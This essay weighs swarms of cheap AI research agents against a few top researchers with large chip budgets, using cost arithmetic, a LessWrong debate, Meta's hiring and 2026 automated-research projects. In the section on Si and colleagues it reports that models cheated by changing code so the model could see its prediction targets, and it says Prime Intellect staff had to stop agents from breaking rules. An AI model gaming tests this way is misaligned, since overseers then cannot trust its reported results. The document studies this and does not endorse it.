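# Many cheap AI research agents or a few top researchers with large compute budgets

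## The question and the arithmetic behind it

AI research needs people or AI systems to think up and run experiments, and computer chips to run them on. The companies that build large AI models never have as many chips as their researchers could use. AI systems can now do part of the work that only human researchers used to do, so a company could spread its computing power over many cheap AI agents that often make mistakes, or give the same computing power to a few of its best researchers for large experiments. People who study AI progress disagree about which choice yields more, and their forecasts depend on the answer. If large numbers of agents can make up for modest skill, a company could multiply its research effort by running more copies of a model it already has. Otherwise, the pace of research will depend on how many chips the company can get and on the judgement of a small group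 of people.

### How AI research uses people and chips

A research project usually begins with an idea for making a model better or cheaper to train, such as a change to its internal structure or a new mix of training text. A researcher or engineer codes the change, trains one small model with it and another without it, and compares the two. If the change helps, the team repeats the comparison on larger models. Many ideas fail during this process. Those that pass may be used in one of the company's biggest training runs, where a wrong choice can waste millions of dollars.

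The hit rate is the share of tested ideas that turn out to be real improvements. It depends partly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Improvements found on small models sometimes fail to transfer across scale, meaning they don't help on large models. That is why companies pay for near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs of their day.

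The chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Researchers more often measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Experiment compute is chip time used to train and test models in order to learn something. Most of it goes toward algorithmic progress, which means getting the same ability from less compute, or more ability from the same compute.

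Companies have to ration this chip time because every team has more ideas for experiments than it can run. Research leaders decide which projects get chips, how many, and for how long. A junior researcher may have to show a result on a small model before getting a larger run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, counts this dependence on chips among the strongest objections to the idea that AI systems could speed up AI research without more hardware. If progress requires experiments that use a lot of compute, extra researchers may eventually have no chips to test their ideas on.

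A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps with little human help. Unlike a human colleague, it needs chip time for its thinking as well as its experiments, which matters for the budget. The chip time used to run the agents themselves is called inference compute. Outside customers pay for it by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word.

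### Where the question comes from

In January 2025 Steve Newman, a software engineer best known for Writely, which became Google Docs, published *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* on the forum LessWrong. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could replace humans at a competitive cost in more than 95% of economic activity, and he described a slow and a fast path to it. On the slow path, AI only about doubles the speed of researchers looking for new breakthroughs. The fast path includes an intermediate period when AI systems still cannot set a research agenda but do most of the work of designing, running and evaluating experiments. Human creativity is still a bottleneck then, but the large number of experiments leads to unplanned discoveries.

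Commenters under the post discussed the fast path. One, an optimist about what cheap AI labour could do, described a scenario to Newman in which AI systems automate most of a research engineer's job and researchers at a company such as OpenAI become as productive as if they worked ten times faster. The commenter gave this about a 20% chance by January 2027. They roughly estimated that 40% of recent progress in language models had come from larger spending on training runs, 20% from better hardware and 40% from algorithmic progress. Ten times the labour would affect only the algorithmic progress, which also depends on compute for experiments.

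Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, doubted the whole picture, arguing that the limits on research are chips and research taste, not engineers' hours. He added that AI engineers would run on the same chips as the experiments, so a company might do better to leave the engineering to humans, whose brains use no GPU-hours. The optimist replied that this had to be worked out in numbers, and then gave some.

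### Fifty agents for the price of a salary

The optimist imagined managing fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Each copy writes 70 tokens a second while it is active. It is active a quarter of the time, because it spends the rest waiting for experiments to finish and the like. Anthropic charged $15 for a million tokens of output. The cost for a year is then

50 copies × 70 tokens per second × ¼ × 31,536,000 seconds × $15 / 1,000,000 ≈ $414,000,

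which the optimist rounded to $400,000. The fifty copies write some 27.6 billion tokens for that money. The optimist noted that the sum is comparable to a salary, and probably much less than an AI company would pay for a top employee.

This estimate is rough and has errors in both directions. It is too high in that the $15 price includes Anthropic's profit margin, which a company running its own model would not have to pay. It is too low in that the optimist left out input tokens, because each costs much less than an output token. But an agent that rereads a large body of code at every step can read many times more tokens than it writes, so the omission may well outweigh the margin.

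A third commenter then asked how much compute the agents would have. If the company spends the same $400,000 a year on chips for experiments, each of the fifty agents gets $8,000 a year. An agent that is active for six hours a day waits for the other eighteen, which adds up to 6,570 hours a year. Spread over those hours, $8,000 comes to $1.22 an hour, which was almost exactly the rent of a single H100 on Vast, an online marketplace for chip time. So the commenter proposed that the disagreement came down to whether "a swarm of unreliable researchers with one good GPU apiece" would achieve more per unit of GPU time than a few top researchers who could keep tens of thousands of GPUs to themselves for months.

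The result of one chip per agent depends only on the price of tokens, the speed of the model, the share of time it is active and the rent of a chip. The number of agents cancels out. An active hour costs 70 × 3,600 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $3.78, and there are three waiting hours for every active hour, so equal spending leaves $1.26 for each waiting hour. (The thread's figure is $1.22 because of rounding to $400,000.)

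The thread's assumed rent of $1.22 per GPU-hour was unusually low. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* described the collapse of the rental market. Nvidia's marketing had projected $4 per GPU-hour over four years, but prices fell below that in less than eighteen months. Latent Space also put the cost of setting up, maintaining and operating one H100 at $50,000 or more before electricity and cooling. At $1.22 an hour, an owner would have to rent it out continuously for more than four and a half years to recover that cost. More recently, in April 2026, a developer advertising a GPU-sharing service on the forum Hacker News gave the cost of eight H100s as about $14,000 a month, or $2.40 per GPU-hour, in a post titled *Show HN*. One seller's round number is a weak guide to the market, but it is about twice the rent the thread assumed.

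Token prices differ several-fold between models, and each extra dollar per million output tokens adds about $27,600 a year to the cost of running fifty agents. The table keeps the thread's assumptions about speed and activity and varies the two prices. The first row uses the thread's inputs without its rounding, and the token prices of $25 and $50 are illustrative.

| Price per million output tokens | Yearly bill for 50 agents | Equal chip money per waiting hour | Rent of one H100 per hour | H100s per agent |
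|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $414,000 | $1.26 | $1.22 | 1.0 |
| $15 | $414,000 | $1.26 | $2.40 | 0.5 |
| $25 | $690,000 | $2.10 | $2.40 | 0.9 |
| $50 | $1,380,000 | $4.20 | $2.40 | 1.8 |

Across this range each agent gets between half a chip and two chips, so a company that splits its money evenly between agents and experiments gets agents that can run only very small experiments. Higher chip rents would probably not change the number of chips per agent much, since the companies that sell tokens also pay for chips and would tend to raise their prices too.

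The optimist replied that by the time agents can do this work, a company will probably spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference, and possibly far more. Five times the $400,000 inference bill is $2 million, or about $6 for each hour that each agent spends waiting. That would rent five H100s per agent at the thread's price, or two or three at $2.40 an hour. Each agent would have more compute than under an even split, but still far less than a frontier training run uses.

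The optimist gave an example to show how far experiment costs could exceed the cost of the agents, but it confuses GPU-hours with GPUs. The optimist calculated that giving each researcher "2k gpu hours" at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $35,040,000 a year. But 2,000 GPU-hours at that price cost $4,000, or $200,000 for fifty agents. That is half of the inference bill, so the experiments would cost less than the agents. The optimist multiplied 2,000 × 24 × 365, which gives the GPU-hours for 2,000 chips running nonstop for a year. If that is what each researcher gets, the figure is right and experiments do cost far more than the agents, because $35 million is about 85 times the cost of all fifty agents. If each of the fifty had 2,000 chips, the company would need 100,000 chips and would pay $1.75 billion a year.

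The larger the chip budget, the less the agents' low price matters. Running the agents takes half of the money in an even split, but just over 1% in the example where all fifty share 2,000 chips. In that example, doubling the price of the agents would add just over 1% to a company's total spending, while spending a third of the chip time on bad experiments would waste about a third of the budget.

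### Several comparisons in one question

The thread's question compares fifty agents with one chip each to people with tens of thousands of chips for months. Fifty agents who each use one H100 during their waiting hours consume about 330,000 GPU-hours a year. Ten thousand chips running for three months consume 21.9 million, which costs about $44 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A swarm would need about 3,300 agents to use that much in a year. A researcher given the fifty agents' yearly GPU-hours could run ten thousand H100s for only about 33 hours. The words "per unit of GPU time" in the original question are meant to correct for this difference in compute, and any fair version of the question has to include them or an equivalent.

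The comparison could also be made at equal budgets instead of equal GPU time. At the thread's prices, the result is nearly the same, because fifty agents cost about as much as one well-paid researcher. A budget of $800,000 covers either the fifty agents or the researcher and leaves $400,000 for chips. The two measures differ when a company has money but cannot get more chips. A salary then takes nothing away from experiments, but every agent does, so the agents' inference has to be counted as GPU time. The optimist conceded that inference comes at the expense of experiments but argued that salaries did too, since a company could still turn money into chips at that time, and allowed that this might be less true later. GPU time is the better measure for a company short of chips, while money is better for an outside laboratory that rents whatever it needs.

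It also matters whether the agents replace the top researchers or work for them. On rereading the optimist, the commenter who posed the question saw the claim was that automated engineering could make a company's existing researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. The commenter had first taken it to mean that cheap agents running many small experiments would produce new insights ten times faster. In the optimist's version, agents write code, keep experiments running and find ways to make each experiment use less compute, while people may still choose what to test. Comparing agents with experts doesn't help a company much in this case, because the experts can use the agents. The company needs to know how much of an expert's work it can hand over, and who should get the chips afterwards.

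The question is about numbers only while the agents are worse researchers than the best people. The commenter who posed it noted that at some point one has to ask whether an AI researcher better than the best humans would also use the GPUs better, which is a question of quality. If it would, the case for concentrating compute would become a case for giving the large chip budget to an AI. In a later reply under the post, Newman judged that AI had entered the awkward intermediate period he had described, and was closer overall to his fast path than to his slow one. He thought models were still brittle and lacked taste and high-level judgement.

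## The case for a few top researchers with large budgets

Ruthenis thinks AI progress comes mostly from picking the right technique and applying it to a big enough model. He cited a claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that 95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly, and that running many experiments is much less useful. The figure seems to be an impression rather than a measurement, but Sutskever has chosen many such experiments. If he is right, a company should care most about who chooses its largest runs, because a bad choice uses up chips that could have tested a better idea.

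### Choosing and combining techniques

Fifty agents with one chip each could choose the best technique if small experiments reliably identified it. Ruthenis argued that they don't, because techniques that work at small scale often fail at large scale, and vice versa. Another participant thought both claims were mostly false, citing studies in which newer algorithms beat older ones at both small and large scale.

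Ruthenis then narrowed his claim. He gave the example of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which learn by attempting problems and getting a reward for correct answers. A model as weak as GPT-2, from 2019, would almost never reach a correct answer, so it would learn very little. A team that tried the method on such a model would probably drop it. He suggested that a technique worth 80% on a large model might be worth only 5% on a small one, where it is hard to tell apart from many other small gains. The objection does not refute this narrower claim, because newer methods can be better at every size while small tests still fail to show which of them will matter most.

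After finding a good technique, the company also has to make it work with all the others in the same training run. Ruthenis imagined a technique that needs the model's intermediate results in one format, while another technique already in use speeds up training by always keeping them in a different format that suits the chip. The team must then drop one technique or find a clever way to reconcile them. He expects a thousand small conflicts like this in a real system, and he thinks only senior researchers know enough about the whole system to resolve them.

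The optimist came closest to answering this in an exchange with Newman about memory. The optimist suggested that a company could train an AI system on its code and infrastructure, so that the system would need only the details of the current project. The optimist estimated that a week of work involves writing fewer than 20,000 lines of code and commands, or about 200,000 tokens, and reading not much more than that. All of it would fit into the million tokens that some models can take in at once, though the optimist admitted that models may not use this text as well as people use long-term memory. Still, much of what a senior researcher knows about conflicts between techniques is knowledge of the code, which an AI system can read, although it is harder to learn from the code which conflicts are worth resolving.

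### Engineers and spare chips

Ruthenis also doubted that a company would have chips for the agents' experiments. He assumed that every chip is already in use around the clock, and pointed out that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, had trouble getting compute.

The optimist partly dismissed this, because researchers could really become ten times as productive even if limited chips kept overall progress from growing tenfold. Engineers who make experiments more efficient would also free some chips for others.

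A third participant questioned what companies were using their busy chips for. They guessed that companies used about 63% of their compute for training, 33% for serving models and 4% for experiments. A company that moved all its training compute to experiments would have around 16 times as much for them. These figures are an outsider's guess, and they support the case for small experiments only if companies learn little from their big training runs. Ruthenis believes that companies learn the most from those runs.

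The commenter who had asked about the swarm of unreliable researchers calculated how much waiting limits the gain from faster coding. In the example, employees spend half their time writing code and half waiting for training runs. If they write code ten times faster, a job that took 1 unit of time takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 units, so they get about 1.8 times as much done. That is close to Ruthenis's upper limit, since he allowed that AI short of AGI might double the speed of research. The optimist replied that people who worked ten times faster would rearrange their work to wait less.

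Ruthenis's argument from hiring is weaker. AI companies have plenty of money, he said, so they would have hired more mid-level engineers if a shortage of them were slowing the companies down. Academic and open-source researchers also run many small experiments, and companies can read their results for free. He concluded that companies already have about as much of this labour as they can use.

But the optimist imagined engineers whom companies can't hire at any salary. These engineers would be at least as good as an AI company's median hire, cost almost nothing, work day and night, and finish in one day what takes a colleague two weeks. A company could train one once, make as many copies as it liked, and stop the copies when it no longer needed them. Companies' hiring decisions therefore show nothing about how useful such engineers would be. Those decisions show at most that another ordinary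 engineer isn't worth the salary, the chips and a manager's time.

The two also disagreed about how rare research taste is. The optimist said engineering makes up most of the labour in AI research. Most people with relevant experience had told the optimist that taste matters somewhat, that many people have it, and that fast execution matters at least as much. The optimist added that AI companies seem to want good engineers about as much as they want research scientists.

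In reply, Ruthenis divided the work into routine programming, harder system design, new ideas for improving models, and high-level decisions about which lines of research to back. Senior researchers make the high-level decisions, relying on their own thinking and discussions, the results of major experiments, and a pool of ideas not yet tested at large scale. Faster engineering brings them results sooner, but Ruthenis thought it would neither speed up their thinking nor improve the ideas in the pool, so he expected a doubling at best.

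That limit holds only if AI systems can't supply good ideas themselves. Ruthenis saw almost no improvement in this ability from GPT-3 to o1. Another participant answered that models were improving quickly on tests of autonomous work, and that an ability can rise for years from far below the human level before anyone sees an original result. Ruthenis allowed that o3 and the GPT-5 or GPT-6 generation could prove him wrong, so his evidence from January 2025 can't settle the matter for later models. He said he would be persuaded if a model could solve harder and harder research problems as it thinks for longer, with little extra human attention, and if the difficulty rose much faster than it does when many copies work side by side. He added the last condition because a model that makes thousands of attempts and keeps the most common answer could otherwise pass without showing any sense of strategy.

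### What companies do with chips and people

AI companies appear to put most of their resources into a few teams and try to hire the very best people for them. This account comes from one participant in the discussion, who based it on conversations with people at the laboratories and invited correction. The same participant believed that a researcher's experiments usually cost more than the researcher's salary.

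Meta is the most public example. In June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, moved the company's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) described the move as a bet on unlimited capital, top talent and computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Zuckerberg had identified talent and compute as Meta's two main shortcomings. *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At* (Palazzolo and Huang) counted two executives and 14 researchers among the early hires, mostly from OpenAI, and expected them to cost Meta hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) put individual pay packages in the hundreds of millions, with some above $1 billion.

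According to AI News, Zuckerberg said that all the laboratories want the same small number of top researchers, and that having "basically the most compute per researcher is a strategic advantage". The Information reported his argument that even very high pay is "quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres. In a hypothetical case, if a researcher decides how to use $1 billion of chip time and gets 10% more out of it than the next candidate would, the difference is worth $100 million. Because the chips cost so much, even a slight advantage in skill can justify a very high salary.

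He also wants the teams to be small. Fortune (2025) reported in September that Meta's TBD Lab, which works on its most advanced models, had about 50 members. Zuckerberg compared it to a boat in which everyone has to row, and said that one person who doesn't pull their weight does far more harm there than in most other parts of the company. On a podcast in June 2026, he said progress takes a very strong group of "a dozen or a couple dozen people" (The Executive Brief, *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds*).

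Meta's heavy spending is good evidence of what its leadership believes, but weaker evidence that the belief is true. Zuckerberg was recruiting when he praised compute per researcher, and he said that it helps to attract people as well as to do the work, so some of that compute serves as a hiring incentive. The people Meta hired from OpenAI may also have been valuable for their knowledge of a competitor's methods, which is different from research taste.

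The habit of concentrating chips shows how companies rank top researchers against other people, but very little about how they would rank them against agents. When Meta built the group in 2025, it could choose between a few excellent people and a larger number of ordinary ones. Capable agents became common only later. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on an account of research at OpenAI, wrote that 2026 was the year agentic engineering, the use of AI agents to write and run code, "really took off" there (Willison, 2026). Ordinary people need managers and meetings, and they are slow and awkward to dismiss. A company can shut down a bad agent at once, although it still loses the chip time that the agent wasted.

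Zuckerberg's June 2026 remark is more useful because he made it after coding agents had spread, and it shows that he hadn't changed his mind about how many people he needed. But a company where a dozen researchers each directed hundreds of agents would also say it needed only a dozen people.

Meta's results are also inconclusive. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Muse Spark, which the company released a year after the reorganisation, its most credible model yet, but also described early research problems and internal politics. Meta had changed its leaders, researchers and chip supply at about the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell which change helped, or whether a larger team would have done as well with the same chips.

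### Lambert's brakes on automated research

Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has made the most detailed recent argument that once AI labour is cheap, the supply of top researchers will limit progress. He first made it in 2025, in *State of play of AI progress*, and published a new version in March 2026, *Lossy self-improvement*, in which he concedes much more to the other side. He now says that AI is automating engineering, that it lets companies run their chips at higher utilisation, and that it will soon take over basic model research, including some decisions about a model's structure. He still expects progress to look more like a straight line than an explosion, because he thinks that adding agents and compute brings more and more waste and repetition.

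One reason to favor a few top researchers is that agents do best when they have a single number to improve. Lambert mentions autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets agents use GPUs directly to lower a model's test loss, which is its error in predicting text it hasn't seen. But a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful to people. The best researchers have to improve many things at once and make many ideas work together, and Ruthenis makes the same point about combining techniques. In post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason, Lambert thinks that more than 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model elsewhere. He remembers similar hopes for AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for model designs while he was a doctoral student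 between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

His example from his own work supports his argument less well. While building Tülu 3, a post-trained model, he and his colleagues found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following data also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. In Interconnects he called this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. But many agents trying different data sets would make lucky finds more often, as long as they tested each model on more than the skill they meant to improve. Newman's fast path relies on such discoveries.

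Lambert's point about new directions is harder to answer. He expects AI to make the industry extremely good at improving what it already does, but doubts that this will produce the next big change of method. Ruthenis similarly argued in a separate post that automating deep-learning research could yield a model that is superhuman at improving models in the ways people improve them now. Even if both are right, companies could still progress much faster for several years, since existing methods may have a lot of room for improvement.

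Lambert also expects company politics to keep humans in control of large budgets. He estimates that the local improvements agents make today use less than $1 million of resources a day, and he doubts that leaders will let AI systems run experiments from start to finish with billions of dollars of compute. He considers this a minor constraint. It could weaken quickly if agents earned larger runs through good results on small ones, as junior researchers do.

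Lambert's main argument is that working in parallel has limits. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and someone has to find useful work for all of them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Lambert writes that some people can keep 30 or 40 busy but few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day, and he expects AI systems that hand out tasks to have the same problem. He argues that the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take will determine how fast research advances.

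He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of a job can be split among *n* workers and the rest can't, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *n*).

The earlier example of employees who spend half their time waiting follows the same formula, with *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 10. The table applies the formula to the numbers of agents Lambert mentions, for three illustrative values of *p*.

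| Share of the work that agents can split | 4 agents | 40 agents | 400 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 3.1× | 8.2× | 9.8× | 10× |
| 99% | 3.9× | 28.8× | 80.2× | 100× |

When *p* is 90%, going from 40 agents to 400 adds very little speed, as Lambert says. When it is 99%, the same increase nearly triples the speed. A reader of Interconnects asked Lambert whether the friction in his argument is fixed or just today's bottleneck, which amounts to asking whether *p* will stay where it is. Lambert's change of view between 2025 and 2026 suggests that *p* has been rising, at least for engineering. His conclusion holds only if *p* stops rising before agents can choose experiments well, and nothing in the law implies that it will.

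## The case for many cheap agents

AI research includes a lot of routine work, such as coding experiments, finding bugs, watching training runs, restarting them when they crash and working out how to get the same answer from fewer chips. The optimist in the LessWrong thread thought that AI systems could greatly speed up research just by doing this work very fast and very cheaply. They would need to be solid engineers, but they wouldn't need much research taste or knowledge of the company's wider plans.

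### Faster staff or smaller experiments

The optimist's tenfold speed-up is in the work of a company's staff, not in AI progress. The optimist thought it plausible, though somewhat unlikely, that scarce chips would keep algorithmic progress from speeding up much even if the staff worked ten times faster. The claim is also compatible with large experiments, because the staff could spend the time they save preparing a single big run more carefully.

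A stronger claim is that a company should replace a few large experiments with many small ones. The commenter who first thought the optimist was claiming this reasoned partly from price, since an hour of a good language model costs about 1% as much as an hour of a developer who knows machine learning. The optimist denied making this claim, but did say that running more small experiments, and finishing each one sooner, was an important part of the gain.

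A public contest offers some support for the stronger claim. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set test loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, making training about 31 times faster. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, sorted the records by how original each idea was. Shallow and moderate changes, such as updating a software library or adjusting a schedule, together made training about 21 times faster. Since speed-ups multiply, the deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One record gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library, a routine change that a cheap agent could make.

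But one of the deep ideas spread well beyond the contest. An early record introduced Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training). The developers of two far larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Many of the shallow changes may have no use outside the contest. The list of records also leaves out failed ideas, as METR points out, so it doesn't show how many attempts each record took.

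### Price, speed and copies

The figure of 1% roughly fits the cost of the fifty agents. At the thread's prices, an agent cost $3.78 per active hour, excluding input tokens. A developer who costs a company $750,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $375 an hour, so the agent costs about 1% as much. For a developer who costs $400,000 a year, or $200 an hour, the figure is about 2%. Even if the agent took ten hours to do what that developer does in one, it would cost about a fifth as much. The optimist expected the first agents capable of the work to be quite expensive, but thought that their price would fall quickly and that companies would have far more chips to run them on.

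Speed matters separately from price because many experiments have to happen in order. A researcher often needs one result to choose the next test, so hiring ten people doesn't make a chain of ten tests ten times shorter. At 70 tokens a second, an agent could write the 200,000 tokens that the optimist allowed for a week of engineering in about 48 minutes. Agents also write plans and failed attempts, but even ten times as much text would take about eight hours.

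The advantage is greatest when experiments are short. Suppose a training run takes five minutes. A person who needs an hour to study the result and change the code can finish about seven tests in an eight-hour day. An agent that needs five minutes for the same steps can finish 144 in 24 hours. But if each run takes three months, the agent's speed makes almost no difference. A company with cheap, fast agents therefore has a reason to prefer small experiments, even though the optimist's claim doesn't require them.

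A company can also start copies of an agent when chips would otherwise be idle, and stop them when another team needs the chips. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which the AI company Prime Intellect let agents run experiments on its idle chips. The company evidently had chips to spare, contrary to Ruthenis's assumption that every chip is busy around the clock, but it found it surprisingly hard to get the agents to use them well.

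### When failures are cheap

An unreliable agent can still be useful when its mistakes cost little and show up quickly. In nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source program for training chatbots, a quick test of a 12-layer model takes about five minutes. On eight H100s at about $3 per GPU-hour, the price in nanochat's documentation, the test would cost about $2. When one idea in 35 works, each improvement costs about $70 in chip time. If every test were instead a $44 million run using ten thousand chips for three months, each improvement would cost about $1.5 billion at the same hit rate.

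Three projects in 2026 used cheap tests in this way. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose ideas, then tested each one by running it. In autoresearch, Karpathy let an agent change nanochat's training code without supervision (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*), and nanochat's *Leaderboard* documents the result. Prime Intellect's agents used H200 chips, a version of the H100 with more memory, to enter a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes.

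| Project | Experiments | Chips | Gain | Checked on a larger model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, training from scratch | 800 ideas per AI model | 8 GPUs per idea | Training time fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes | No |
| Si and colleagues, teaching mathematics | 500 ideas per AI model | 1 GPU per idea | Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4% | No |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | About 700 | 8 H100s for the final check; no figure for the search | Training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours | Yes, from 12 layers to 24 |
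| Prime Intellect | About 10,000 | About 14,000 H200-hours | 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the human baseline | None reported |

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In Karpathy's autoresearch project, a single agent worked for two days, repeatedly changing the training code, training a small model for a fixed time and checking one score. It completed an experiment about every four minutes and found 20 changes that helped. The project is therefore an example of running many experiments, not of using many agents. Karpathy wants later versions to resemble a community of researchers working in parallel.

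If the agent had one machine with eight H100s, the setup nanochat is built for, the search used 384 GPU-hours and cost about $1,150. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model that matches GPT-2, and its training time fell by 11%. Each later run of that size saves about 1.8 GPU-hours, so the search would save as much compute as it used after about 220 runs. This is the saving the optimist meant when arguing that good engineering frees chips for other experiments.

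Doubling the number of layers is a modest check, and another setting in nanochat had failed a similar one. The batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, suited the 12-layer model but was too small for a 26-layer one. A human contributor had also just saved more time than all 20 of the agent's changes combined, by finding a new training dataset that worked after Karpathy had tried several without success. The switch cut training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%.

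Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older field that had disappointed Lambert. In an online discussion, one commenter argued that a standard statistical search would have found most of the agent's changes much faster. Karpathy conceded that the agent tends to tune settings unless it has more specific instructions. But according to Kahn, he also stressed that it can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet.

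In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun's code. Training time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, and some of the changes that helped were to the model's structure, which goes beyond tuning. The agent had borrowed other people's published ideas, but borrowed ideas can produce large gains. In METR's analysis of the speedrun, ideas that contributors took directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas they adapted added a factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented added a factor of 1.6. An agent that only tries out published ideas could still do much of this work.

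Karpathy expects every leading AI company to use swarms of agents to tune small models and to move the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. He calls this "just engineering", but admits it is much more complex at scale. His agent worked with 630 lines of code, and a frontier company's training code is vastly longer.

### Testing hundreds of ideas by running them

Si and colleagues built a system that tests ideas in batches. A language model describes 50 or 80 ideas in plain language and turns each one into a code change, and a scheduler runs the changes on whatever chips are free. The model then receives the results and writes the next batch. Some new ideas combine earlier successes, while others must differ from those already tried. Each search lasted ten rounds. In training from scratch, each test took 25 minutes, so 800 ideas used at most about 2,700 GPU-hours.

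Most of the ideas weren't good. In the mathematics task, GPT-5's new algorithms had an average accuracy of 44.5%, below the 48.0% of the method they were meant to improve. The best one reached 60.0%. If researchers had to adopt an idea without testing it, they would do better to keep the original method. But they can test every idea and discard the failures, so the bad ideas only waste chip time.

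Claude 4.5 Sonnet achieved the best mathematics result, 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford graduate course that set the same task with the same time limit. In training from scratch, the best result was 19.7 minutes, far behind the human record of 2.1 minutes, although many contributors had worked toward that record for a year and a half.

Running more rounds didn't reliably help. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached its best mathematics score by the third round, and only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding clearly better ideas as the search went on. Models also cheated on the tests. Several times during development, they changed the code so that the small model could see the text it was supposed to predict. The researchers had to close such loopholes before failures became easy to detect.

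### What larger numbers did not fix

Prime Intellect ran more than ten times as many experiments as the longest of these searches, using two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents needed 2% fewer steps than the human baseline. They were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but when the company required new ideas, none improved the baseline. The agents depended on new methods from human contributors to keep improving. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the work, but also to restart agents and stop them from breaking the rules. Three months later, the record claimed by humans had fallen to 2,600 steps.

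In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compared 18 models over 153 runs, each with eight H200s and no internet access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, while several models closed less than 10%. After 24 hours it was already about 230 steps ahead of the weakest models, compared with a difference of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model. The ranking barely changed when models were compared after equal numbers of experiments, so the better models weren't ahead just because they ran more of them.

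Almost every model found similar ideas, but the weaker ones handled them badly. They dropped an idea after one noisy result, or mistook a crash caused by their own code for a failure of the idea. The stronger models repeated borderline tests and later went back to ideas that had failed. This weakens the argument that unreliable workers are useful wherever failures are cheap to detect. A $2 test can expose a useless change, but a careless agent may also discard a useful one without anyone noticing. This is less of a problem for the optimist's own claim, which assumed competent engineers.

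All of these searches used small models, and most started from methods with obvious room for improvement. In July, METR (2026) warned that agents may solve many textbook or toy problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that frontier companies use.

Running the agents also takes computing power. Prime Intellect's agents used 23.9 billion tokens in two weeks, nearly as many as the thread's fifty agents would write in a year. That total includes cached tokens, which have a lower price because the model has already processed the text. At an illustrative average of $0.50 per million, the tokens would cost about $12,000, compared with $42,000 for the experiments at $3 per GPU-hour. At $5 per million, they would cost about $120,000, nearly three times as much as the experiments.

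Training can also worsen the problem Lambert raised, that similar models tend to propose similar solutions. When Si and colleagues rewarded a model for ideas that worked, it learned to repeat two simple ones, which made up 51 of its 128 proposals at the start and 119 near the end. The average proposal improved, but the best did not. A company that pays for fifty copies may therefore get far fewer than fifty different ideas.

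## The mixed view: top researchers directing many agents

By the end of the LessWrong thread, two participants had stopped treating cheap agents and top researchers as competitors for the same chips. The commenter who had asked about the swarm of unreliable researchers accepted that agents could make a company's existing staff more productive, and thought companies would then divide their compute even less equally. If agents or other better tools help the best researchers get more out of an extra chip than an average researcher does now, a company has a reason to move chips from average researchers to the best ones.

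The commenter added that this wouldn't require AGI, only that top researchers spend most of their time on work that less capable systems can do. Ruthenis could accept part of this view, because he also wanted senior researchers to choose the large experiments.

### Why agents could make compute less equal

In the thread's example of an employee who spends half the time waiting for training runs, coding ten times faster raised output by only about 80%. The simplest way to avoid this wait is to start the next job while the last one is training. Suppose each job takes four hours of coding and a four-hour training run, and every run uses the same number of chips. The table shows how many jobs a researcher can start in an eight-hour day, on average, if some runs finish overnight.

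| How the researcher works | Jobs a day | Chip time used |
|---|---|---|
| Codes by hand and waits for each run | 1 | 1× |
| Codes by hand and starts the next job during each run | 2 | 2× |
| Has agents code ten times faster and waits for each run | 1.8 | 1.8× |
| Has agents code ten times faster and starts the next job during each run | 20 | 20× |

A researcher who never waits can do twenty jobs a day, but needs twenty times the chip time. If the company has no spare chips, it must take them from other people, and it will want to give them to whoever chooses the best experiments. Without agents, the best researcher could run only as many experiments as they had time to code, but agents could let that one person use as many chips as a whole team used to.

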